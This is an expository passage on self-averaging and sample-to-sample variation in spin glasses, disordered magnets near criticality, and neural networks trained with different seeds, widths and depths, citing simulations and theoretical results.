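Newman and Stein (2003), in *Nonrealistic Behavior of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, note that Pastur and Shcherbina used a slightly modified version of the model's Hamiltonian (its energy function). Guerra describes Pastur and Shcherbina's order parameter as the response to a random external field. A field is useful because without one, each state and its mirror image are equally likely, so every spin averages to zero. An order parameter built from those averages would then be zero in every sample. Guerra avoids this by using q², which is the same for a state and its mirror image.

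### Which quantities differ

Physicists had expected this result since the early 1980s. *Self-averaging correlation functions in the mean field theory of spin glasses* (Mézard and Parisi, 1984) lists the free energy, the internal energy and the magnetization as self-averaging. It lists the weights of the equilibrium states, the overlaps between them and the magnetic susceptibility as quantities that vary from sample to sample, however large the samples are.

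The susceptibility, which measures how fast the magnetization changes with an applied field, can fail to self-average even though the magnetization self-averages. The magnetization comes from the slope of ln Z as a function of the field, and the susceptibility comes from its curvature. ln Z is convex in the field, and when convex functions approach a smooth limit, their slopes approach the slope of the limit, but their curvatures need not approach its curvature. Guerra uses the same property of convex functions, with temperature in place of the field, to show that the energy self-averages.

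Ritort and Sales (2000), in *A conjectured scenario for order-parameter fluctuations in spin glasses*, state that all finite-order derivatives of the free energy self-average. This is more than convexity guarantees and appears to conflict with the 1984 list, probably because the two statements concern different limits. A field that stays fixed while the sample grows will eventually select among the valleys, while a sufficiently weak field leaves their weights unchanged.

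Mézard and Parisi also projected the spins onto an eigenvector of the coupling matrix. They found that the thermal average of the squared projection self-averages, but the square of the projection's thermal average does not.

### Broken ergodicity

The overlap distribution describes full equilibrium, in which a sample visits all its valleys in proportion to their weights. A real spin glass does not reach this equilibrium. *Broken ergodicity* (Palmer, 1982) treats it as staying in one region of its possible states, called a component, throughout the observation, so its time average differs from the average over all states. Palmer therefore proposes computing thermal averages within each component, then using the probability of ending up in each one to find the distribution of possible measurements.

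What counts as a component depends on how long we wait. Stein and Newman's *A New Look at Broken Ergodicity* summarizes Palmer's definition, which starts from a chosen time and probability. A region is a component if a system that starts inside it is still there after that time with at least that probability. The system must also have had time to visit a representative set of the region's states.

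High free-energy barriers keep the system inside. The typical time to cross a barrier of height B grows as exp(B/T), so the highest barrier the system can cross grows only logarithmically with time. If it makes one attempt every picosecond, it takes about a second to cross a barrier of 28T and a year to cross one of 45T. Stein and Newman compare this to lakes in mountain valleys. As time passes, the water level rises and small lakes merge into larger ones.

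A system will cross a barrier of fixed height in some finite time. *The Effect of Pure State Structure on Nonequilibrium Dynamics* (2007) uses this to distinguish metastable states, whose barriers stay the same height as the system grows, from pure states, whose barriers grow without limit. In a large enough sample, a system that starts in one pure state stays there longer than we could wait.

The lake picture can mislead if taken too literally. Stein and Newman tested it on a particle moving at low temperature across a lattice with random barriers. It worked in one dimension, but in two or more the particle could go around high barriers, and it kept moving into new regions instead of returning to old ones. The barriers that confined it also did not grow logarithmically with time. A system of many spins is closer to these cases than to the one-dimensional one because its space of states is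 very high-dimensional.

### Samples and valleys

A spin glass can therefore give different results for two reasons. The same piece of alloy, cooled twice, may end up in different valleys even though its couplings are the same, and two different pieces also have different couplings. Neural networks would have a similar ambiguity if training has valleys of this kind.

An ordinary ferromagnet shows why we need to distinguish variation between repeated coolings of one sample from variation between samples. Below its critical temperature it can be magnetized up or down, so repeated cooling gives different results, but all large samples have the same two valleys. In the spin glass, the thermal average of the overlap q is zero by symmetry while the mean of q² stays above zero, and Panchenko infers from this that the overlap is not self-averaging. The ferromagnet also meets this condition, so the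 condition does not prove that samples differ. Guerra's M² avoids this problem because it averages over all the valleys of each sample before we compare samples.

Mézard and Parisi wrote in 1984 that the replica method tightly mixes broken ergodicity with variation between samples, and that it would be highly desirable to disentangle them. Ritort and Sales study two numbers that help:

G = (variance of M² between samples) / (total variance of q²)

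A = (variance of M² between samples) / (mean of M²)²

G is the share of the variance that comes from differences between samples. The rest comes from differences between pairs of states in the same sample. A is the relative variance R of M².

Guerra's inequality amounts to G ≥ 1/3 in large samples, and Guerra proved that G is exactly 1/3 at almost all temperatures where the overlaps vary. One third of the variance of q² is therefore between samples, and two thirds is within them. In Parisi's solution, this follows because if two separate pairs of replicas are drawn from one sample, the second pair has the same overlap as the first with probability 1/3, and otherwise its overlap is an independent draw from the distribution averaged over samples.

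In the random energy model, differences between samples also account for one third of the variance of q². When a sample is observed twice, it is either in the same state both times, with q = 1, or in two unrelated states, with q close to 0, so M² equals Y. The variance of Y between samples is m(1 − m)/3, where m = T/Tc, and the total variance of q² is m(1 − m).

But G can be 1/3 even if the samples hardly differ, because the total variance may be just as small. Ritort and Sales give the example of spins that do not interact, each in its own random field. As the number of spins grows, A falls to zero, yet G approaches a nonzero value, which is 1/3 in the limit of zero temperature. We therefore also need A to show that samples really differ. *How the Replica-Symmetry-Breaking Transition Looks Like in Finite-Size Simulations* reports that, in simulations of models related to Sherrington and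 Kirkpatrick's, the curves of A for different sizes merge below the transition and stay clearly above zero.

### The dispute over realistic spin glasses

In copper-manganese, the interactions between spins weaken with distance, so it is not obvious that any of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick results apply. The usual test case is the Edwards-Anderson model, where only neighbouring spins interact.

In *Metastates and Replica Symmetry Breaking*, Newman, Read and Stein (2022) distinguish global properties of a glass, such as its transition temperature, which normally agree between samples, from the correlations between particular spins, which depend sensitively on the couplings. In Parisi's solution, however, the overlap distribution varies between samples even though it is a global property.

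In *Non-Mean-Field Behavior of Realistic Spin Glasses*, Newman and Stein (1995) argued that the overlap distribution must self-average in an infinite short-range glass. An overlap distribution for the whole lattice should not depend on which site we choose as the origin, so it should stay the same if we shift all the couplings by a few sites. Because the couplings are independent and have the same distribution everywhere, a standard theorem implies that any quantity unaffected by such shifts has the same value for almost every set of couplings. Newman and Stein gave two constructions of a distribution with this shift symmetry and concluded that the main features of Parisi's solution do not carry over to realistic spin glasses.

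Parisi replied in *Recent rigorous results support the predictions of spontaneously broken replica symmetry* that they had defined different objects from the usual ones. As he describes it, the first construction fixes the couplings inside a box and averages over all those outside it. For a large box inside a much larger sample, this already amounts to averaging over samples, so replica symmetry breaking also predicts that the result self-averages. His own claim was about the overlap distribution of a finite sample with all its couplings fixed.

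In *Response to Parisi's Comment on "Non-mean-field behavior of realistic spin glasses"*, Newman and Stein disputed this reading of their constructions. They also objected that if there are many pure states, Parisi's distribution should have no limit as the sample grows, and that any infinite-size version would have to either self-average or depend on the choice of origin. But they allowed that a "nonstandard" form of Parisi's picture might survive.

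The limit does not exist because of an effect called chaotic size dependence. Suppose we fix the couplings on an infinite lattice, cut out larger and larger cubes around one point, and each time look at the spins in a small window at the centre. As the cube grows, the correlations in the window converge if there is only one pair of mirror-image pure states, but keep changing if there are many pure states.

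The frequencies can converge even if the correlations do not. Newman and colleagues compare this to a chaotic orbit, whose position is unpredictable but which spends a definite fraction of its time in each region. The corresponding distribution for a spin glass, the metastate, gives the fraction of cube sizes at which each thermodynamic state appears in the window. In the nonstandard picture, finite samples can differ because they show different states, even though the distribution of overlap patterns is the same for almost every set of couplings. The 1995 theorem therefore does not show that large finite samples must agree.

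The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model may still be a poor guide to short-range glasses. Newman and Stein proved in 2003 that if its temperature goes to zero slowly enough as N grows, any fixed finite group of spins takes every possible arrangement infinitely often. This happens because each coupling becomes negligible when divided by √N, while every added spin brings N new couplings. In the Edwards-Anderson model, couplings keep their strength as the lattice grows. The same behavior there would make every arrangement of the spins a lowest-energy state, which is impossible.

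Simulations of short-range glasses look more like Parisi's solution. Palassini and two co-workers (2003) measured A and G in Edwards-Anderson models at low temperature and found that the order parameter does not self-average and that G is 1/3 throughout the low-temperature phase. Because they also measured A, their result does not depend on G alone, whose value is ambiguous. Like any simulation, theirs had to extrapolate from finite samples.

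The number of lowest-energy states in a short-range glass is still unknown. Newman and Stein (2026) define a coupling's flexibility as the change in its value that would make a different state the lowest in energy. If changing one coupling could alter the flexibilities of a nonzero fraction of all the couplings in an infinite lattice, there would have to be more than one mirror-image pair of lowest-energy states. Their paper, *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses*, shows that changing one coupling cannot alter that many flexibilities.

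Part of the proof relies on self-averaging, meaning that the distribution of flexibilities, averaged over the metastate, is the same for almost every set of couplings. If there were only one pair of lowest-energy states and it met the condition, changing a single coupling would shift the average flexibility of the whole lattice, which would contradict self-averaging. The full proof also covers cases with many pairs. A short-range glass could still have many lowest-energy states without meeting the condition, so the result does not settle the question.

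## Random magnets at their critical point

Large samples can differ even in a material that is not a glass. In a ferromagnet with random but positive couplings, every coupling favours aligned spins, so the lowest-energy states are all spins up and all spins down. Large samples behave alike at almost every temperature and differ only close to the critical temperature Tc, above which the magnet has no magnetization of its own.

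### One block instead of many

The block argument for self-averaging works only if the blocks are larger than the correlation length ξ. Slightly above Tc, a ferromagnet's spins form patches within which they point the same way, and ξ is roughly the size of the largest patches. As the temperature approaches Tc, ξ grows as |T − Tc| to the power −ν, where ν depends on the kind of magnet. Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues put ν at 0.683 for three-dimensional magnets with spins or bonds missing at random (*Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems*). Halving the distance to Tc therefore makes ξ about 1.6 times as large.

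At Tc, ξ is as large as the side L of the sample, so the whole sample is one block, and adding spins makes that block bigger. A bigger block has more couplings, so its average coupling varies less from sample to sample. But it is also more sensitive to small differences in that average. Whether samples become more alike as they grow depends on which effect is stronger.

The correlation length can depend on the kind of average. *Random polymers and delocalization transitions* (Monthus and Garel, 2006) describes a two-dimensional magnet whose random couplings vary in one direction only. At its critical point, the average correlation between two spins a distance r apart in that direction falls as r to the power −0.38. The typical correlation falls as exp(−w√r), where w is a random number of order 1. For r = 100 and w = 1, ignoring constant factors, the average is 0.17 and the typical value is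 0.00005, because nearly all of the average comes from rare, strongly correlated cases.

### The 1995 simulations

Wiseman and Domany simulated the Ashkin-Teller model, which has two kinds of spin, one of each on every site of a square lattice. A coupling K acts between neighbouring spins of the same kind, and a second coupling Λ links the two kinds. They made each bond strong or weak with equal probability, and in most of their models the strong K was about ten times the weak one. With Λ = 0 the model reduces to the ordinary Ising magnet, with one spin per site. With Λ = K it becomes the four-state Potts model, where each site takes one of four states and neighbours have lower energy if their states match. A symmetry of the model gives the critical temperature exactly.

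The block argument predicts that the relative variance R falls as L⁻² in two dimensions. This held at twice the critical temperature, where the fitted exponents for the energy, magnetization, specific heat and susceptibility were all between −2.04 and −2.13.

At Tc, by contrast, the susceptibility of the Potts model showed no self-averaging. Its relative spread between samples was 0.29 on lattices with 24 sites to a side and 0.32 on lattices with 192. The larger lattices have 64 times as many sites, so under strong self-averaging the spread would have shrunk eightfold, to about 0.04. The magnetization also showed no self-averaging in the Potts model or in the models between it and the Ising magnet. For the Ising magnet, the spread of the susceptibility was smaller, about 0.2, and Wiseman and Domany called the results for both susceptibility and magnetization inconclusive.

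When the strong bonds were only twice as strong as the weak ones, R started small but rose steadily with lattice size. Weak disorder can therefore seem unimportant in small samples but matter more in large ones.

Some of the measured spread is thermal noise, because each simulation has a finite length. Wiseman and Domany estimated the noise within each sample and subtracted its average variance from the variance between samples. This correction hardly mattered for the susceptibility, where the noise was 1 to 2% of the mean. For the specific heat, the noise was 4 to 5% and the spread only 6 to 13%, so those results are less certain. The specific heat seemed to self-average weakly, but that may be true only for the sizes they could simulate.

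### Each sample has its own critical temperature

The temperature at which a finite sample's susceptibility peaks serves as its effective critical temperature, since a finite sample has no sharp transition. A sample with slightly stronger couplings stays magnetized up to a slightly higher temperature, so its effective critical temperature is higher. If we measure many samples at one temperature near Tc, some are above their own critical temperature and others are below it, so we are comparing magnets that are effectively in different phases.

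How much this matters depends on two temperature ranges. The first is the spread of the effective critical temperatures, δTc. The second is the width of the peak, which is roughly the range where ξ would exceed L, and it shrinks as L to the power −1/ν. If δTc is much smaller than the width of the peak, all samples are at nearly the same point on their curves. R is therefore roughly the square of the ratio,

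R ~ (δTc / L^(−1/ν))².

In 1995 Wiseman and Domany assumed that δTc follows the central limit theorem. A sample in d dimensions has about Lᵈ couplings, so their average varies as L^(−d/2), and so should the critical temperature. This gives

R ~ L^(2/ν − d).

For disordered systems, ν has been proved to be at least 2/d, so the exponent is never positive. Unless ν is exactly 2/d, samples should therefore become more alike as their size increases, though the differences may shrink very slowly.

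### Aharony and Harris's theory

Aharony and Harris (1996), in *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points*, reached a different conclusion for many magnets. They used the renormalization group, which replaces each small block of spins with one effective spin, then repeatedly does the same to the effective spins. Each step multiplies the mean susceptibility and its standard deviation between samples by the same factor. The factor cancels in R, so we can compute R at whichever step is easiest.

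At Tc, the last step, when a single effective spin represents the whole sample, is the easiest to analyze. R for the susceptibility is then the variance of that spin's local critical temperature, in suitable units. We still need to find how this variance changes from step to step.

The Harris criterion, an older rule, gives the condition under which the variance shrinks. If we divide a magnet into regions of size ξ, the average coupling in a region, and hence its local critical temperature, varies by about ξ^(−d/2). Near the transition, this variation becomes negligible compared with the distance to Tc if the magnet without disorder has ν greater than 2/d. Disorder is then called irrelevant, the variance shrinks at every step, and R falls as L^(2/ν − d), as Wiseman and Domany had predicted.

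If ν for the magnet without disorder is less than 2/d, disorder is relevant. The variance first grows and then settles at a fixed value above zero. R therefore tends to a universal constant, which does not depend on details such as the lattice or the initial amount of disorder. The distribution of the susceptibility across samples also keeps a fixed, non-Gaussian shape. The effective critical temperatures do not follow the central limit theorem. Their spread δTc shrinks only as L^(−1/ν), as fast as the width of the peak, so the ratio of the two does not depend on sample size.

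### Tests in three dimensions

Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, tested both cases. For irrelevant disorder they used an Ashkin-Teller model with a negative Λ, on lattices of up to 256 sites per side. For both the susceptibility and the magnetization, R fell as about L to the power −0.54, as the theory predicts. This is weak self-averaging, and it is slow, since a lattice with a hundred times as many sites would still have slightly more than half the spread between samples.

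For relevant disorder they used an Ising magnet on a cubic lattice with some spins missing. Each site held a spin with probability 0.8 in one version and 0.6 in another. They ran the first on lattices with 4 to 64 sites to a side, with 1,479 to 32,000 samples at each size. In both versions R seemed to approach the same constants, 0.156 for the susceptibility and 0.055 for the magnetization, which correspond to relative spreads of about 40% and 23%. *Evolution of the universality class in slightly diluted (1>p>0.8) Ising systems* lists almost the same value for the susceptibility, 0.155, and zero for the magnet with no spins missing.

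These values of R could not settle the disagreement by themselves, because the 1995 formula predicts that R in this magnet falls as L to the power −0.066, a drop of only 9% between sizes 16 and 64. The spread of the effective critical temperatures was a better test. With 60% of sites occupied, it shrank as L to the power −1.42. The central limit theorem predicts −1.5, and Aharony and Harris's theory predicts about −1.40. The exponents are close, but the errors are about 0.01, and Wiseman and Domany concluded that their own earlier assumption was wrong.

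Wiseman and Domany (1998) write in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems* that if a quantity is not self-averaging, a larger sample "does not improve the statistics of its measurement". A sample with 64 sites to a side has 64 times as many sites as one with 16, but the typical error in estimating the mean susceptibility from either one is about 40%. Only using more samples reduces the error, and averaging over a hundred brings it down to about 4%.

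The differences in critical temperature behind this are tiny, with a spread of about 0.14% of Tc at size 64, according to fits in the same paper. When Wiseman and Domany measured each sample at its own peak instead of at Tc, R for the susceptibility fell by a factor of about 70, and the spread fell from 40% to about 5%. Most of the disagreement between samples at Tc therefore came from differences in their critical temperatures. The remaining 5% did not shrink with size either, so samples also differ slightly in the shape of their curves.

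The results also depended on how the samples were prepared. When every sample had exactly 60% of its sites occupied, R for the susceptibility was only 0.061 on the largest lattice. If each site is filled independently, the number of spins in a sample with 80 sites to a side varies by only about 0.1%. Yet fixing this number reduced the variance of the effective critical temperatures by a factor of more than three. Wiseman and Domany mention preliminary results suggesting that the two methods agree only for very large samples.

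The effect is hard to see in a laboratory because a piece of metal is much larger than ξ except extremely close to Tc. With ν = 0.683, the correlation length at a temperature 0.01% away from Tc is roughly 500 atomic spacings. A sample a centimetre across then contains around 10¹⁴ blocks of that size, so its susceptibility is very close to the average over samples.

More recently, Vatansever, Kanbur and colleagues (2026) extended the result to other quantities in *Dynamical Critical Properties of the Random-Bond three-state Potts Model*. They simulated 10,000 samples for each lattice size and disorder strength, on square lattices of up to 384 sites to a side. They found that R approaches a nonzero value both for the specific heat and for the time the simulated energy takes to become uncorrelated with its earlier values. They also found a nonzero R for the specific heat without disorder, where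 all samples are identical, and attributed it mainly to noise between simulation runs. Their formula for R does not subtract this noise, so the values for disordered samples probably include some of it too.

### The energy

In the 1995 simulations, the variance of the energy per site did shrink at Tc. With strong disorder it fell as L to a power between −1.72 and −1.86, slightly more slowly than the L⁻² of strong self-averaging. With the weakest disorder it fell only as L to the power −1.30. This weak self-averaging is consistent with Aharony and Harris. Near Tc the energy has a large part that varies smoothly with temperature and a small singular part that comes from the critical correlations. Their theory covers only the singular part and predicts the same R for it as for the susceptibility. As the sample grows, the singular part becomes a smaller share of the energy per spin, so the total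 can self-average even if the singular part does not.

*Lack of self-averaging of the critical internal energy* (Agrawal, Dotsenko and colleagues, 2026) studies two coupled Ising magnets with weak disorder. The researchers found that the relative variance of the critical energy rises toward a constant as the system grows. Their simulations showed no self-averaging for the two-dimensional Ising magnet either. They infer that the free energy doesn't self-average at the critical point.

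Only the singular part of the free energy can fail to self-average at the critical temperature Tc. The argument that bounds the variance of the free energy in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, one coupling at a time, also works here at any temperature. The relative variance of the total free energy therefore falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of spins, even at Tc.

### Random fields

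Disorder can also act on the spins directly. Pal and Gupta (2025), in *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in presence of random fields*, studied magnets whose spins are arrows with n components. Every spin interacts equally with every other, and a different random magnetic field acts on each one. Distance plays no role, so the model has no correlation length and no blocks.

For arrows that rotate in a plane (n = 2), Pal and Gupta calculated a critical temperature of 0.4607 for one strength of the random fields, in units where the coupling is 1. They then simulated 1,000 draws of the fields. At a temperature of 0.3, R for both the magnetization and the susceptibility fell as N grew. At 0.46, both rose with N, so larger samples were less alike than smaller ones over the range of N simulated. Pal and Gupta expect the same for other values of n but did not simulate them.

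A rough estimate explains the rise. The random fields on N spins nearly cancel, leaving an average field of order 1/√N that differs between samples. At Tc, the magnetization is proportional to the cube root of the field, so this leftover field produces a magnetization of order N^(−1/6). Thermal fluctuations produce a magnetization of order N^(−1/4), which shrinks faster as N grows. The thermal part is about the same size in every sample and can be larger when N is small, but in large samples the leftover field determines the magnetization, which therefore differs between samples.

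By this estimate, R at Tc grows until the leftover field dominates, then stays constant. Aharony and Harris similarly predicted that in magnets with short-range interactions and weak random fields, R rises steeply as the sample grows and then levels off. Pal and Gupta's simulations show only the rise. Since 0.46 is slightly below the critical temperature, R there should eventually fall again in much larger samples.

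## What plays the part of disorder in a trained network

In a magnet, the couplings are clearly the fixed disorder and the spins are what changes. In a neural network, either the training data or the weights can be treated as the disorder, and the choice determines what an average over seeds represents.

### The data as disorder

During training, the weights change and the data stay the same, so we can treat the weights as the spins and the training data as the couplings. The energy is the loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. Gardner took this approach in the 1980s, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed it in 1992 into a theory of learning from examples. It is still the usual choice (Li 2025, *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*).

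If the training data plays the part of disorder, a quenched average is an average over datasets. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) uses such an average to bound how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The bound depends on the size of the last layer rather than the total number of parameters.

Averaging over seeds differs from averaging over disorder because the data stay fixed. Five runs with different pretraining seeds correspond to one piece of alloy cooled five times. The seed affects only where the weights end up, as in broken ergodicity, so a seed average is an average over the regions that training can reach, weighted by how often it reaches each one. These regions may differ in failure rate, but they need not, just as a ferromagnet has the same energy whether it ends up magnetized up or down.

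### The weights as disorder

When someone tests a finished model, the weights are fixed and the answer varies, because the software samples a new one each time. The weights are now the quenched disorder, and five training runs correspond to five pieces of alloy. The mean of the five models' failure rates is a quenched average, because we measure each model's rate first and average afterwards.

Physicists have long studied a version of this called the Hopfield network, in which training sets the couplings between neurons, and the neurons then switch on and off until they settle. In *Learning About Learning*, Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026) store the letters H and X in a network of 100 neurons. When the network starts from a damaged H, it settles into the correct one.

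A language model's answers are easier to sample than the states of a magnet. The software draws each word directly, so it doesn't have to wait for equilibrium and can't get stuck in a local energy minimum. Twenty answers to one prompt are twenty independent draws, but the variation between models is harder to sample.

Trained weights are also an unusual kind of disorder. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model the couplings are independent random numbers, but a network's weights are independent and random only before training. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, treated neurons as spins and weights as couplings, and proved that an untrained network is a layered version of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick glass, with replica symmetry breaking. When they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, an ordered phase soon replaced the glass. So theorems about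 random couplings don't automatically apply to a trained network.

Barney and colleagues say that once training determines the couplings, there is no longer an ensemble to average over. We can create one by training repeatedly, as Li did with ten small networks. Li gave the neurons of each network random thermal motion and measured the overlap between their states at different temperatures. The overlap curves differed more between the ten networks than between repeated measurements of one network. They also changed during training after the accuracy had stopped changing, so two networks with the same accuracy can have different curves.

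### What counts as size

Self-averaging concerns what happens as samples get larger. For a trained model, "size" could mean the number of test prompts, the width (the number of neurons in each layer), or the total number of parameters.

Testing on more prompts measures each model more precisely but doesn't reduce the differences between models. Suppose the true failure rates of a recipe's runs have a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and we test each run on its own random set of 1,000 prompts. Test noise has a standard deviation of about 0.54 points, which raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to 1.14 points. With 100,000 prompts it falls to about 1.00 point, where it levels off, and the relative variance R levels off at 1/9. The number of prompts therefore corresponds to measuring time, not to system size.

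Width is closer to what physicists mean by size, and most of the theory is about width. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that this theory almost always describes how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights. A failure rate is instead an average over inputs with the weights fixed. We can therefore use results about width to determine whether runs agree on a given prompt, but we still have to work out what that implies for the failure rate.

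### Two limits of infinite width

In a network whose output is a sum over the N neurons of its last layer, the terms have random signs before training, so they mostly cancel and the sum is of order √N. The network's behavior as N grows depends on how we scale the sum.

If we divide by √N, the untrained output stays random at any width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what training does in this case. As the width goes to infinity, each weight needs to move only slightly, and the network learns by a fixed rule for extrapolating from the training inputs to other inputs. This rule, called the neural tangent kernel, is the same for every seed. After training with a squared loss until the network fits the data, its prediction for an input x is

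f(x) = g(x) + f₀(x) − h₀(x).

Here g extrapolates from the correct labels and is the same in every run. The function f₀ is the network's random output before training, and h₀ extrapolates from the values of f₀ at the training inputs. At a training input, h₀ equals f₀, so all runs agree. At a new input, h₀ and f₀ generally differ by an amount that depends on the seed, so the predictions do not self-average however wide the network is, even though the extrapolation rule does.

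If we divide by N instead, the random part of the untrained output shrinks as 1/√N. Training can still produce a large output by shifting many neurons in a coordinated way, and the network learns new internal features in the process. Researchers call this the mean-field or maximal-update scaling. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculated how much such networks differ between random initializations. In the infinite-width limit, each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from one distribution, and a prediction is an average over neurons. As in the block argument, with neurons as the blocks, the variance of a prediction across seeds therefore falls as 1/N. Simulations of two-layer networks trained on a single example agreed with this result.

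The result is weaker with more data. In a two-layer linear network with N hidden neurons, trained on P examples, the variance adds a term of order P/N to the training error, and the leading-order theory breaks down when P is comparable to N. Large language models train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, so the theory does not guarantee that their predictions are independent of the seed.

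### Experiments on width

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths with the mean-field scaling in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They called a property consistent if, beyond some width, its values all lie in a small interval with high probability. A width of about 128 was enough for CIFAR-5M, a set of five million small images, and about 512 for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, needed a width of around 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At these widths the networks had nearly the same loss and gave nearly the same predictions on individual test examples.

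The agreement was best early in training. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks gradually fell behind wide ones, so a width that was sufficient at first was too small later. Part of the gap was variance between initializations, which Vyas and colleagues removed by averaging the outputs of several networks. Most of the gap remained, because narrow networks were also worse on average. Repeated passes over the same data made the results less regular, and when half of the labels were noisy, the variance between initializations was much larger.

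Vyas and colleagues warn that their conclusion holds only when training time stays fixed as width grows. In practice, developers train larger models for longer. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) covers that case and reports that the normalized loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide, whether the seed sets both the initialization and the data order or only the initialization. The paper's explanation is that the noise within one run is strongly correlated over time, which reduces the variance. This is good evidence that loss behaves regularly across sizes, but two models with the same loss can still answer a given prompt differently.

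Even the loss is not always consistent across seeds. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model eight times with an ordinary recipe, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The mean of all eight is about 23, which is worse than six of them. A developer would notice such a failure and discard the run, but could miss a difference that doesn't affect perplexity.

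### Adding layers

Making a network deeper can undo the effect of making it wider. Each layer of a plain deep network multiplies the size of the signal by a random factor, so the size of the output is a product of these factors, like the partition function of the chain with random bonds. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) shows that when an untrained ReLU network grows with the ratio of depth to width fixed at γ, its output tends to a Gaussian random number multiplied by a log-normal one, meaning one whose logarithm is Gaussian. The log-normal factor has a mean square of 1, but its typical square is exp(−5γ/2).

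For 50 layers of width 100, γ is 0.5, so the typical square is 0.29 and the relative variance of the square is about 11. Doubling both depth and width leaves these numbers unchanged, even though the network has about eight times as many weights. The parameter count alone is therefore not enough to define size. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) confirms that the limiting distribution depends on the ratio of depth to width.

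Earlier work cited in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) found that the neural tangent kernel also stays random when depth and width grow together. The paper itself shows that in residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the two limits can be taken in either order if the layers are suitably scaled. Transformers have such connections, so the result for plain networks may be too pessimistic for them. These results all concern networks before training.

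### Is training glassy?

If the data are the disorder, it matters whether training behaves like the cooling of a glass. A glass slows down because it has to cross higher and higher barriers. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) applied methods from glass physics to the training of several networks and found that training slowed instead because more and more directions in the space of weights became flat. Near zero loss, the weights drifted along the bottom of the loss landscape without crossing barriers. Only networks with too few parameters for their task showed typical glassy behavior.

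The state of a glass also depends on how it was prepared. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar dependence in image classifiers by changing the scale of their initial weights. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate (small steps), every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent removed it.

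The training recipe therefore determines how much the starting point affects the trained network. But Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each scale of the initial weights, so their experiment shows when that scale stops affecting the trained network and doesn't show when the seed stops affecting it.

### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, asked which source of randomness matters most. In their main test, they trained a 14-layer image classifier for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They varied one source at a time, such as the initial weights, the order of the data or the rounding behavior of the graphics processor, and trained 100 models for each. All sources produced nearly the same amount of variation among the models.

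They then removed all randomness except one change. In each run they picked one initial weight and changed it by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, test accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch and 10.42 points after three. By the end the gap was down to about 0.1 points. Across 100 runs of each kind (20 for ImageNet), this single bit usually caused almost as much variation as all the sources together:

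| Network and task | Spread of accuracy, all sources (points) | Spread of accuracy, one bit (points) | Images on which two runs disagree, all sources | Images on which two runs disagree, one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.09 | 20.7% | 20.6% |
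| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.56% | 0.30% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every run, but individual predictions often differ. On CIFAR-10, predictions differ less between runs of larger networks, but those of an 18-layer network on the harder ImageNet task differ as often as those of the 6-layer network on CIFAR-10. A small language model behaved similarly. Summers and Dinneen found no divergence between runs of linear models, but the instability appeared when they added one hidden layer.

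In some networks, changing one bit of one initial weight affects the trained model nearly as much as replacing all the initial weights. This sensitivity explains why rerunning the same pretraining seed can give a different model. It also rules out one way of proving that a failure rate self-averages. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the variance of the free energy is small because each coupling can change the free energy only slightly. Applying the same argument to training, with the initial weights as the independent random numbers, would require each weight to have little effect on the trained model. Accuracy is still nearly the same in every run of these networks, but this argument can't explain why.

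Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when the divergence happens. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and other random choices. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect, and after half of training only very large changes produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

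Summers and Dinneen seem to disagree with Kwok and colleagues about timing. When Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then introduced randomness, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. But they left the randomness on for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change. The two groups also measured different things, and Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples.

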